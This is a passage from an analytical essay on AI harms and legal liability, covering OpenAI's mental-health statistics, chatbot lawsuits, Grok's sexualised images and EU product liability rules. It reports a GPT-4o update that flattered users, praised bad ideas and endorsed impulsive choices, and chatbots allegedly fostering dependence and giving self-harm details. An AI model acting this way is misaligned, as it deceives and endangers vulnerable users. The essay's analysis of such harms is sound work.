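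OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company still applied the existing version on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses the idea of severe harm in its definition of systemic risk.

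### What 1.2 million people a week can and can't show

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society put the number at 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dataconomy reported that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups may overlap, so the figures can't be added to get a total.

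Most of the 1.2 million people in distress may have been in distress before they opened the app. In American government surveys, about 5% of adults report having seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and more than 1% report having made a plan. Any service with 800 million users will include many such people. The chatbot may have helped some of the 1.2 million, made no difference to others and made things worse for the rest, but the estimate doesn't show how many people are in each group.

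About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users die at that rate, about 72,000 of them do so every year, for all sorts of reasons. A chatbot that raised the rate by 1% would cause about 720 deaths a year, and one that lowered it by 1% would prevent as many, but OpenAI's count of distressed conversations could be the same in both cases. An additional 720 deaths would also be below the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework.

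After OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, the share of test answers that followed its rules rose from 77% to 91% for suicide-related prompts and from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The error rate in ordinary use is probably lower than in these tests, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases. Applying the 9% failure rate for suicide-related prompts to 1.2 million people a week would therefore probably overstate the number who get a bad answer, at 108,000, and a bad answer doesn't always hurt anyone. The improvement does suggest that many of the earlier failures were avoidable, which matters in judging whether a company took reasonable precautions.

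OpenAI's newer figures instead count referrals to law enforcement. On October 30, 2026, in a post mainly about preventing violence, the company wrote that it had made over 200 in the third quarter. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline. Without knowing how many referrals were mistaken, readers can't tell how much violence they may have prevented or how many innocent people had to explain themselves to the police. A mistaken referral is itself a concentrated harm, caused by the safeguard. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI has promised a fuller Community Safety Report in 2027.

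### GPT-4o: release, rollback and retirement

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model to both free and paying users in May 2024. The Washington Post later reported that staff had felt pressured to finish the safety tests in about a week. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners on safety.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made its model much more flattering. The updated model praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to reverse the update three days later, and in May it explained what had gone wrong. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because the standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block future launches.

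This is an unusually clear example of a diffuse benefit outweighing a concentrated harm in a company's decision. Each user in the trial liked the answers a little more, and those small preferences were easy to measure. The people whom a flattering chatbot might harm, such as someone in a manic episode, were too few to affect the average. The decision to roll back the update was also easy, because the company could restore the previous version within about a day and few people missed the new one.

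Removing the whole model was much harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some because they had come to depend on it as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company removed it again on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then families had sued over deaths they linked to the model, but OpenAI's stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some people.

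If that 0.1% refers to roughly 800 million users, about 800,000 people lost a model they preferred. Most could switch easily, but the loss may have been severe for an isolated person who had talked to GPT-4o every evening for a year, so the retirement probably caused some concentrated harm of its own. OpenAI cited low use rather than danger, so the decision is little evidence of how it weighed that loss against the safety of other users.

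### Guessing who is a teenager

OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers and people in crisis in September 2025, soon after the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company. It began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said apply safety rules more consistently, and it planned a way for users to name trusted contacts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). At the end of that month, it added parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress.

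In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. If the estimate is too uncertain to classify someone as an adult, ChatGPT applies its rules for minors, which adults can lift by proving their age. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, but gives freedom much more weight when users are adults.

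A safeguard like this reverses the usual pattern by placing a small burden on many people to greatly benefit a few. Suppose 720 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users are adults and the system wrongly treats 2% of them as minors. Then 14.4 million adults have to upload a selfie or an identity document, or accept a more limited product. On Voorhoeve's principle, their inconvenience doesn't count against a teenager's life. But some losses are more serious, such as when a teenager with abusive parents stops confiding in a chatbot because it could alert the parents.

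OpenAI launched a separate ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 while it faced a string of lawsuits over harm to young people (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*). In October, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk because it had failed in five key areas of the group's tests (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). These results suggest that the protections work less well than parents might assume, though they don't show how often teenagers come to harm.

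Later that month OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking, even if the information is available on other websites. This will be slightly less convenient for historians and journalists. The company is also working to limit what ChatGPT tells users it predicts are minors about weapons and similar subjects, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end a chat when a user is fixating on violence. The 2025 Model Spec told the model never to quit a conversation about a user's mental health, and it will be hard to follow both rules when the same person is suicidal and threatening someone else.

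### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. A 14-year-old user in Florida died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October. The company first tried to make the chats safer by introducing a separate model for teenagers in late 2024 and weekly reports for parents in early 2025.

On October 29, 2025, the company went much further and announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat altogether by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce that over the following weeks. It cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such chats might affect teenagers even if the content filters worked perfectly. This was a different explanation of the problem from its earlier one, because filters can't prevent harm that comes from the relationship itself.

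Minors made up less than 10% of users, according to the company, so it could afford the ban. The ban resembles an inalienability rule because teenagers can't regain access to the chats by accepting the risk, even with a parent's permission. The company said it was sorry for those who used the characters creatively and offered them tools for making videos and stories instead. Some teenagers complained that they had lost a hobby or a source of comfort, while others wrote that they were relieved to stop.

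Weighing the total benefit against the total harm would require knowing how many teenagers the characters helped and how many they hurt, but the company gave neither number. Without them, the ban was a bet that the teenagers who were hurt mattered more. The ban may well have been right, given how severe the worst outcomes were, but it came 20 months after the boy's death.

### Grok's sexualised images of real people

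Most of the people harmed by xAI's Grok were not its customers. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis or less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children. It extrapolated these totals from a sample of 20,000 images, and they don't show how many different people the images depicted.

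Elon Musk at first accused critics of seeking an excuse for censorship. On January 9, 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images with Grok in public replies. This may have reduced the number of images and made users easier to trace, but it did not help a woman whose picture a subscriber edited. The subscription fees went to the company, whereas the compensation view would at least require payment to the person harmed.

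By January 14, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California were investigating. X then announced that it would stop everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok on the network to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It said it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised images in most of their first attempts, even when they told it the person had not agreed.

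Few users lost anything important. People could no longer use Grok to see how they would look in a swimsuit, which a rule based on consent would have allowed. But such a rule would be harder to enforce, because a program can't easily check that the person in a photo is the one asking. The threat of bans probably sped up the decision a lot, since the images had been just as harmful two weeks earlier.

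### Why a company might avoid writing the numbers down

None of the three companies published an estimate of the gains and losses when it announced these decisions. They may have had no reliable numbers, and American courts also give them a reason not to write such estimates down.

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel tank fire badly burned six people. A judge later cut the sum to about $1.1 billion. The jury had seen a 1973 memo in which an engineer multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 per death and divided the result by 41 million vehicles to get about $2.40 a car. American agencies use the same arithmetic but assign a much higher value to each life.

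In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to such calculations. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults written cases about a car company that had sold a vehicle with a fatal safety defect. In some versions the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save, and in others it hadn't. Participants tended to punish the company more when it had done the analysis. They punished it more still when it had used a higher value of life, although a higher value leads to safer designs. They seem to have started from that figure and looked for a penalty large enough to exceed it.

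In the worked example, $30 million of safeguards reduced the number of losers from 500 to 200. Suppose another $50 million would spare 100 more people, whose losses total $30 million. On the net-benefit view, the company should not spend it. But if the company records this reasoning, a lawyer can tell a jury that it looked at 100 ruined families and decided they weren't worth $50 million, while a company that never did the calculation can say it didn't know.

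The jurors' reaction has some justification. Someone who knowingly lets people come to harm may deserve more blame than someone who was careless, and on the rights view a small saving per customer doesn't excuse a death. But punishing companies for keeping a record of these trade-offs also rewards them for not finding out about harms. Companies can also discuss trade-offs only aloud, route the discussions through lawyers to keep them confidential, or describe the trade-offs in words too vague to use in court. In 2014 regulators published a 2008 presentation in which General Motors told employees to avoid dozens of words in their reports, including "defect" and "deathtrap".

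It is uncertain how much this affects AI companies. Viscusi's participants read short summaries and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear both sides and argue with each other. Nobody outside the companies knows what they write internally. Lists of factors without numbers, like those in Anthropic's constitution, have an innocent explanation, since no one can write a reliable formula for every conversation. OpenAI even disclosed that it had overruled uneasy testers before the GPT-4o update, although a plaintiff's lawyer could use that admission against it.

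Viscusi proposed in 2015 that companies get legal protection for their risk analyses and value lives as highly as government agencies do. That would reduce the legal risk of honest analysis, but it could also shield a company that used the right value of life but a badly biased estimate of the number of deaths. A legislature could instead require every large developer to estimate severe harms before a release and update the estimate afterwards, so that lacking a record would count against the company.

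## Can injured people prove their case in court?

A company's records of the risks it accepted matter most once an injured person sues. When a company doesn't offer to pay, the compensation view depends on lawsuits in which each injured person has to persuade a court that the AI system caused the loss and that the company is legally responsible.

### What a claimant has to show

In the United States, people hurt by an AI system usually sue for negligence, strict product liability or both.

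| | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company owed the claimant reasonable care | The company supplied a product as part of its business |
| Fault or defect | The company was careless | The product was defective, even if the company was careful |
| Causation | The carelessness led to the injury | The defect led to the injury |
| Damage | The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises | The same |

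When the harm comes through conversation, injured people often have trouble proving that the defendant owed them a legal duty. In 1988 California's highest court ruled against parents whose son had died by suicide after pastors at his church counselled him. It held that the pastors, who weren't therapists, had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. An AI company can argue that it owes a suicidal user no more than a pastor does. The user's family can reply that the company designed the chatbot and profits when people keep talking to it.

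A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error in an individual unit, an unsafe design, or inadequate warnings. Chatbot users all get much the same program, so lawsuits over chatbots concentrate on design and warnings.

To prove causation, a claimant must normally show that the injury would probably not have happened without the carelessness or defect. The link must also be close enough for a court to hold the company responsible. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an *intervening cause*, a free choice that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions, such as when the wrong produced the state of mind that led to the suicide, or when a hospital had the person in its care.

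A claim can also fail because the claimant can't prove harm, even when the chatbot was plainly wrong. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, was being sued for embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025, according to OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn (2025). The journalist hadn't believed the answer, and Walters couldn't show that it had harmed him.

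### Weighing one safeguard

Many American courts decide whether a design is defective with a *risk-utility test*. They ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, and whether its benefits would have outweighed its costs. Judges use similar reasoning in negligence cases. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner is careless if

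*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens.

Suppose a chatbot company could prevent two deaths a year by adding a safeguard that costs $5 million a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $20 million a year, so the design without the safeguard is defective. Inconvenience to users also counts as a cost. If the safeguard interrupts 20 million harmless conversations a year, at 50 cents each, the total cost rises to $15 million and the safeguard is still worth adding. With 40 million interruptions, the total is $25 million and the company may leave the safeguard out.

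The test weighs this one safeguard, not the whole product, so a company can't defend itself by showing that its chatbot brings users $200 million in benefits a year. In this respect the law is stricter than a comparison of total gains and losses.

This test is also more lenient than the compensation view. Suppose the company adds the safeguard and deaths caused by the chatbot fall from five a year to three. If no other safeguard is worth its cost, the design is not defective, and the families of those three people will probably get nothing. Liability for design is therefore close to ordinary negligence under this test, although it is called strict.

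If the company leaves the safeguard out, each family instead has to prove that the safeguard would have saved their relative. It would have saved two of the five people, so without further evidence there is a 40% chance that it would have saved any particular one. Courts generally require a probability above 50%, so all five families could lose even though the omission killed two people. If the safeguard would have saved three of the five, the chance would be 60% and all five families could win.

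California, where most of the chatbot suits are, makes the test easier for claimants. Under a 1978 decision about a loader that injured its operator, a claimant there only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A claimant can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

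### Garcia and the question of whether a chatbot is a product

Megan Garcia, the mother of the 14-year-old Character.AI user who died in Florida in 2024, brought the first of the major chatbot cases. She sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes the company's two main defences. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars suits over harmful words, and that product liability law doesn't cover a service or intangible ideas.

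American courts had accepted both arguments in cases about older media. In 1988 a California court dismissed a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who relied on its mushroom guide and then needed liver transplants.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Under that distinction, a parent can sue because an app fails to check users' ages, but not simply because a character expressed a dark view of life. The distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence, because the harm from its design comes through what it says.

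Conway also wrote that she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Tech Justice Law, a legal organisation that represented Garcia, went further than the judge did, summarising the ruling as meaning that the outputs are not protected speech because no human intends them. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, an American free-speech group, argued that an appeals court should review the question at once because early rulings on a new technology have lasting effects. In July Conway refused to allow an early appeal.

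The free-speech argument is partly about diffuse benefits. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, a critic of the suits says people should be able to create works without fear of liability for what a tiny fraction of the audience does. This argument is persuasive for a novel, because the author can't adapt it to a reader in crisis, but it is weaker for a chatbot, which responds to each user and can often detect signs of distress.

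Conway also kept Google in the case. She ruled that Garcia could sue it as the maker of a defective component, based on allegations that it had supplied technology built into the app and knew of the dangers. Garcia's claim about warnings avoided part of the causation problem, because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of the risks.

The parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. Judge Conway had assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges must on a motion to dismiss, so the case ended without a decision on whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts. The settlement may have compensated this family well, but other families can't use it to prove their own cases or to learn what their claims are worth.

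### Raine and the defence of misuse

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Watwe's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT made their son emotionally dependent on it, gave him information about how to kill himself and offered to help him write a note. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), the parents present bad answers as faults in the product's structure. For example, they ask whether warning signs detected by OpenAI's monitoring should have changed how ChatGPT behaved.

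OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the death was "not caused" by ChatGPT and resulted from the boy's "misuse" of it (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*). Its terms of use barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. But manufacturers usually have to guard against foreseeable misuse. OpenAI had written rules for how its models should respond to suicidal users, so it can hardly argue that it foresaw no such misuse.

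OpenAI has a better argument about causation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that Adam had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. A jury could conclude that the safeguards were working and he might have died anyway, or that a product that detected the danger that many times should have done something other than continue the conversation.

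Under California law, ChatGPT must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not have been the only cause, and a defendant can't escape liability just because the victim was unusually vulnerable. The Raines also have a record of what ChatGPT told their son, which is much better evidence than someone living near a power plant has about its smoke. But the record can't show what he would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation or alerted his parents.

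### Dozens of cases before one judge

In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California for six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases, including the Raines', according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The joint proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431).

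The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, looked at eight of the twelve and found that five concern deaths and two concern minors. In four, the claimants allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Breaking a safety law can count as carelessness in itself, in which case the claimants would not have to argue about what reasonable care requires. But the law covers only deliberate help, and it will be difficult to show that anyone at OpenAI intended a user to die.

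Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product and whether GPT-4o's design was defective. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) finds that courts increasingly ask whether a particular feature works like something product law already regulates, such as a warning or a safety mechanism, instead of deciding whether software in general is a product.

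That approach helps claimants propose an alternative design. A language model has no single part that an engineer could replace, and retraining it to fix one kind of answer may change others. It is much easier to describe an age check, an alert to a parent or a rule for ending conversations, and to estimate its cost. OpenAI has since adopted some of these measures. California courts allow claimants to cite such later improvements in strict liability cases, though not to prove negligence. The rule helps the families, but it could make a company hesitate to improve a product while people are suing over it.

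The proceeding, in which Microsoft is also a defendant, has grown quickly. At a hearing in July 2026, lawyers said that the number of suits could soon double from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the claimants (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

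Each family still has to prove that ChatGPT caused their particular loss. The evidence can differ greatly between cases, as it does in three suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October and expects to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15 after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, OpenAI can't point to earlier risk factors as it did with Adam Raine. The claimants in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are alive and say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. They can testify about what happened, but experts may disagree about whether the chatbot made them ill or they turned to it because they were already becoming ill.

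Causation may be easier to prove when ChatGPT gives specific medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that it drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A doctor can testify about what happens when a patient stops such a drug. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes another suit, in which a Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. His lawyers have to show when he would have gone to hospital without that advice.

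Suits against social media companies, which raise similar arguments about design, also give claimants some reason for optimism. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes that state court trials in New Mexico and California ended in verdicts against such companies over harm to minors in March 2026. A feed that shows other people's posts is different from a chatbot that writes its own answers, but the verdicts suggest that juries are willing to blame a product's design for psychological harm.

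### Victims who never used the chatbot

Some of the people harmed never used ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing in state court, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and his estate is suing in federal court, alleging that it contributed to his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). In April 2026 a federal judge refused OpenAI's request to halt the federal case in favour of the state one (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). Adams's estate has the simpler moral case, because she accepted no terms of use and misused nothing, but it still has to connect ChatGPT's words to another person's crime.

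The family of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University faces the same difficulty. According to Rinkerman, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman's delusions and helped him plan, and that OpenAI should have had a human review such conversations. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the accused gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

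A 1976 California decision required therapists to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Later decisions mostly limited the duty to victims the therapist could identify. If courts applied the same limit to AI companies, they would allow a claim over the killing of a woman whose ex-boyfriend had named her in a chat, but might not allow one over the killing of a student who happened to be on campus during an attack. The law would then treat identified and statistical victims differently, even though the company could have prevented either death by the same means.

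People who never used the chatbot also start without the evidence, because the conversations are in someone else's account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that one woman who sued OpenAI over an alleged stalker obtained an order within days requiring the company to give her lawyers his chat logs. She already knew that he used ChatGPT, but a victim who didn't know that would have no reason to ask for the logs.

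### What the states can prove more easily

On June 1, 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. Its ten claims include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state wants civil penalties and changes to how OpenAI treats children's data, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports.

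Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14. They mainly allege that the company falsely told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, safeguards that users can easily get around, and a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say OpenAI didn't keep. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

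Texas followed on October 23 by suing OpenAI under its consumer protection law (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that the attorney general, Ken Paxton, was then running for the US Senate with support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Paxton's political interest is a reason not to rely on elected officials to choose which injured people get help, though it doesn't make the claim wrong.

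A state that sues over deception has to show that OpenAI made misleading claims, but it generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the most difficult part of the families' cases. OpenAI can argue that broad statements about safety are opinions, not promises, but that argument is weaker for a specific claim such as an age rating. Penalties normally go to the state, so a complete victory could change ChatGPT without compensating the families.

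### Europe's new rules on proof

The European Union has tried to make these cases easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, even if a business gives it away. It exempts only software that people develop or share outside any business, such as a volunteer's open-source program.

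A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges have to consider foreseeable misuse and the needs of the product's intended users, which would count against a chatbot for teenagers that can't handle a teenager in crisis.

Under the directive, if the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. American claimants already have broad rights to demand documents, but claimants in much of Europe have had few. The directive also requires courts to presume some facts unless the company disproves them.

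| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The company fails to disclose the evidence, the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely |

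The last presumption could matter a lot for AI, since even the developer often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Its effect depends largely on how national courts read "likely". If they require a probability above 50%, the presumption mainly lets claimants prove their case with less technical detail.

A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability, so the directive protects the right to compensation with an inalienability rule. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm. A company remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. In some countries, however, a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

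The new directive doesn't settle whether a chatbot's harmful answer is a defect. An Austrian newspaper once told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, and the preamble to the new directive still excludes pure information. A company whose chatbot gives a patient a dangerous medication schedule will probably compare the chatbot to the newspaper. The patient can answer that the software composed the schedule for one person, so the fault lies in how the product works.

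The new rules will also exclude many people because of when a product was released. A European family whose child died after using GPT-4o can't rely on them, because OpenAI released that model in 2024. The rules can cover later models, and older products that their makers substantially modify after the deadline.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

The new directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination, a wrongly refused loan or a false accusation of fraud. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with such claims where national law already allowed them.

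Claimants would still have had to prove fault, such as a failure to follow a safety duty in the AI Act. If they proved it, and the fault had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. Claimants would also have had to show that the output led to the damage. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

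The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Calls to revive it have continued in 2026. Opponents argue that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already give companies enough new rules, but neither law makes it easier for a family wrongly accused of fraud to win compensation. The proposal would still have left that family with a good deal to prove, so reviving it unchanged would solve only part of the problem.

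### False statements in German courts

German law makes it easier to stop a false statement than American law does. A person or organisation can ask a German court to forbid the statement without proving carelessness or financial loss. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how a campaign group was funded, treating Grok's post on X as xAI's own statement. Mark Walters might have won a similar order in a German court, though he would not have received money.

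Google's AI summaries, which appear above its search results, raise the same issue on a much larger scale. That month, an association of doctors asked a Frankfurt court to block a summary about a cosmetic operation. The court refused because the summary, read as a whole, was not wrong. It accepted that a false summary could in principle break competition law, since Google dominates search and users who read the summary may never visit the doctors' pages.

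An order of this kind works well for an identified victim who sees the false statement and can quote it, but it does little for someone who loses a customer because of an answer only the customer saw.

### People whom the courts leave out

American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the compensation and pay the costs themselves until the case ends. A lawyer who wants at least to break even will take a case only if

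*p* × *f* × *D* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of winning, *f* is the lawyer's share, *D* is the compensation and *C* is the cost of the case. With a 40% chance of winning and a one-third share, a $300,000 loss from the worked example gives the lawyer an expected fee of $40,000, before costs. Experts on the design of a language model could easily cost more than that. For a $5,000 loss the expected fee is $667, so someone who loses that much by following a chatbot's tax advice has little chance of finding a lawyer.

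Claimants can each spend less on evidence by sharing the work of gathering it. If evidence about a chatbot's design costs $6 million, each claimant's share is $250,000 when 24 people sue and $120,000 when 50 do. Even a shared cost is affordable mainly in cases of death or very serious injury. People with small losses need a class action or a collective suit by a consumer organisation, and those work best when everyone suffered the same harm in the same way.

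Other people have no records. A chatbot user may have deleted the conversations, and someone rejected for a job or flagged for fraud by a program may never learn that a program was involved. Disclosure rules help only people who suspect enough to sue, and the company may still resist handing over evidence, as Workday did when it withheld its bias tests from the job applicants suing it.

Courts are least able to help when harm is visible only in statistics. If a product multiplies the rate of some injury by *R*, the chance that it caused any particular case, without other evidence, is

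(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

The chance that a product caused a particular person's injury exceeds 50% only if the product more than doubles the rate of that injury. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, the chance that it caused any one of their suicides would be about 1%. At $10 million a life, the roughly 720 extra deaths a year would amount to $7.2 billion of harm, yet no family could win on the statistics alone. Some could win with chat logs, but the logs may look much the same whether the chatbot caused the death or the person would have died anyway. The same calculation applies to neighbours of the Southaven plant who develop heart disease, and they have no logs to use as evidence.

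## Do compensation schemes reach the people who were harmed?

When many people have suffered the same harm and few of them could win in court, a government or company sometimes sets up a scheme to pay them. On the compensation view, a deployment is acceptable only if the people it harms are actually paid, so it matters how well past schemes have worked.

A compensation scheme works well if it pays a large share of victims, pays them quickly, covers their losses, and keeps its overhead low. In the worked example, such a scheme would pay each of the 500 people harmed $300,000 soon after the loss and spend no more than 33 cents on overhead for each dollar it paid them.

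### How often an AI incident leads to payment

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) looked at what happened after 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public register of AI controversies that volunteers compile mostly from news reports. It found compensation in 65 incidents, about 6%. Someone took legal action in 176, and those responsible made a public statement in 541. The payments included €3,800 that a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur over damaging autocomplete suggestions, and $10.5 million that two related companies provided to people affected by inaccurate background checks.

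The researchers used every complete entry submitted before December 2024. They drew up a list of possible responses by studying 200 incidents chosen at random from the 671 that had led to action beyond statements. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read the summary and linked articles for each incident and mark which responses had occurred. In a sample they checked, 87% of its answers matched those of human coders.

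That accuracy is good enough for common responses but less reassuring for rare ones. If the model wrongly recorded a payment in only 2% of the incidents without one, about 20 of the 65 would be mistakes. It may also have missed some payments.

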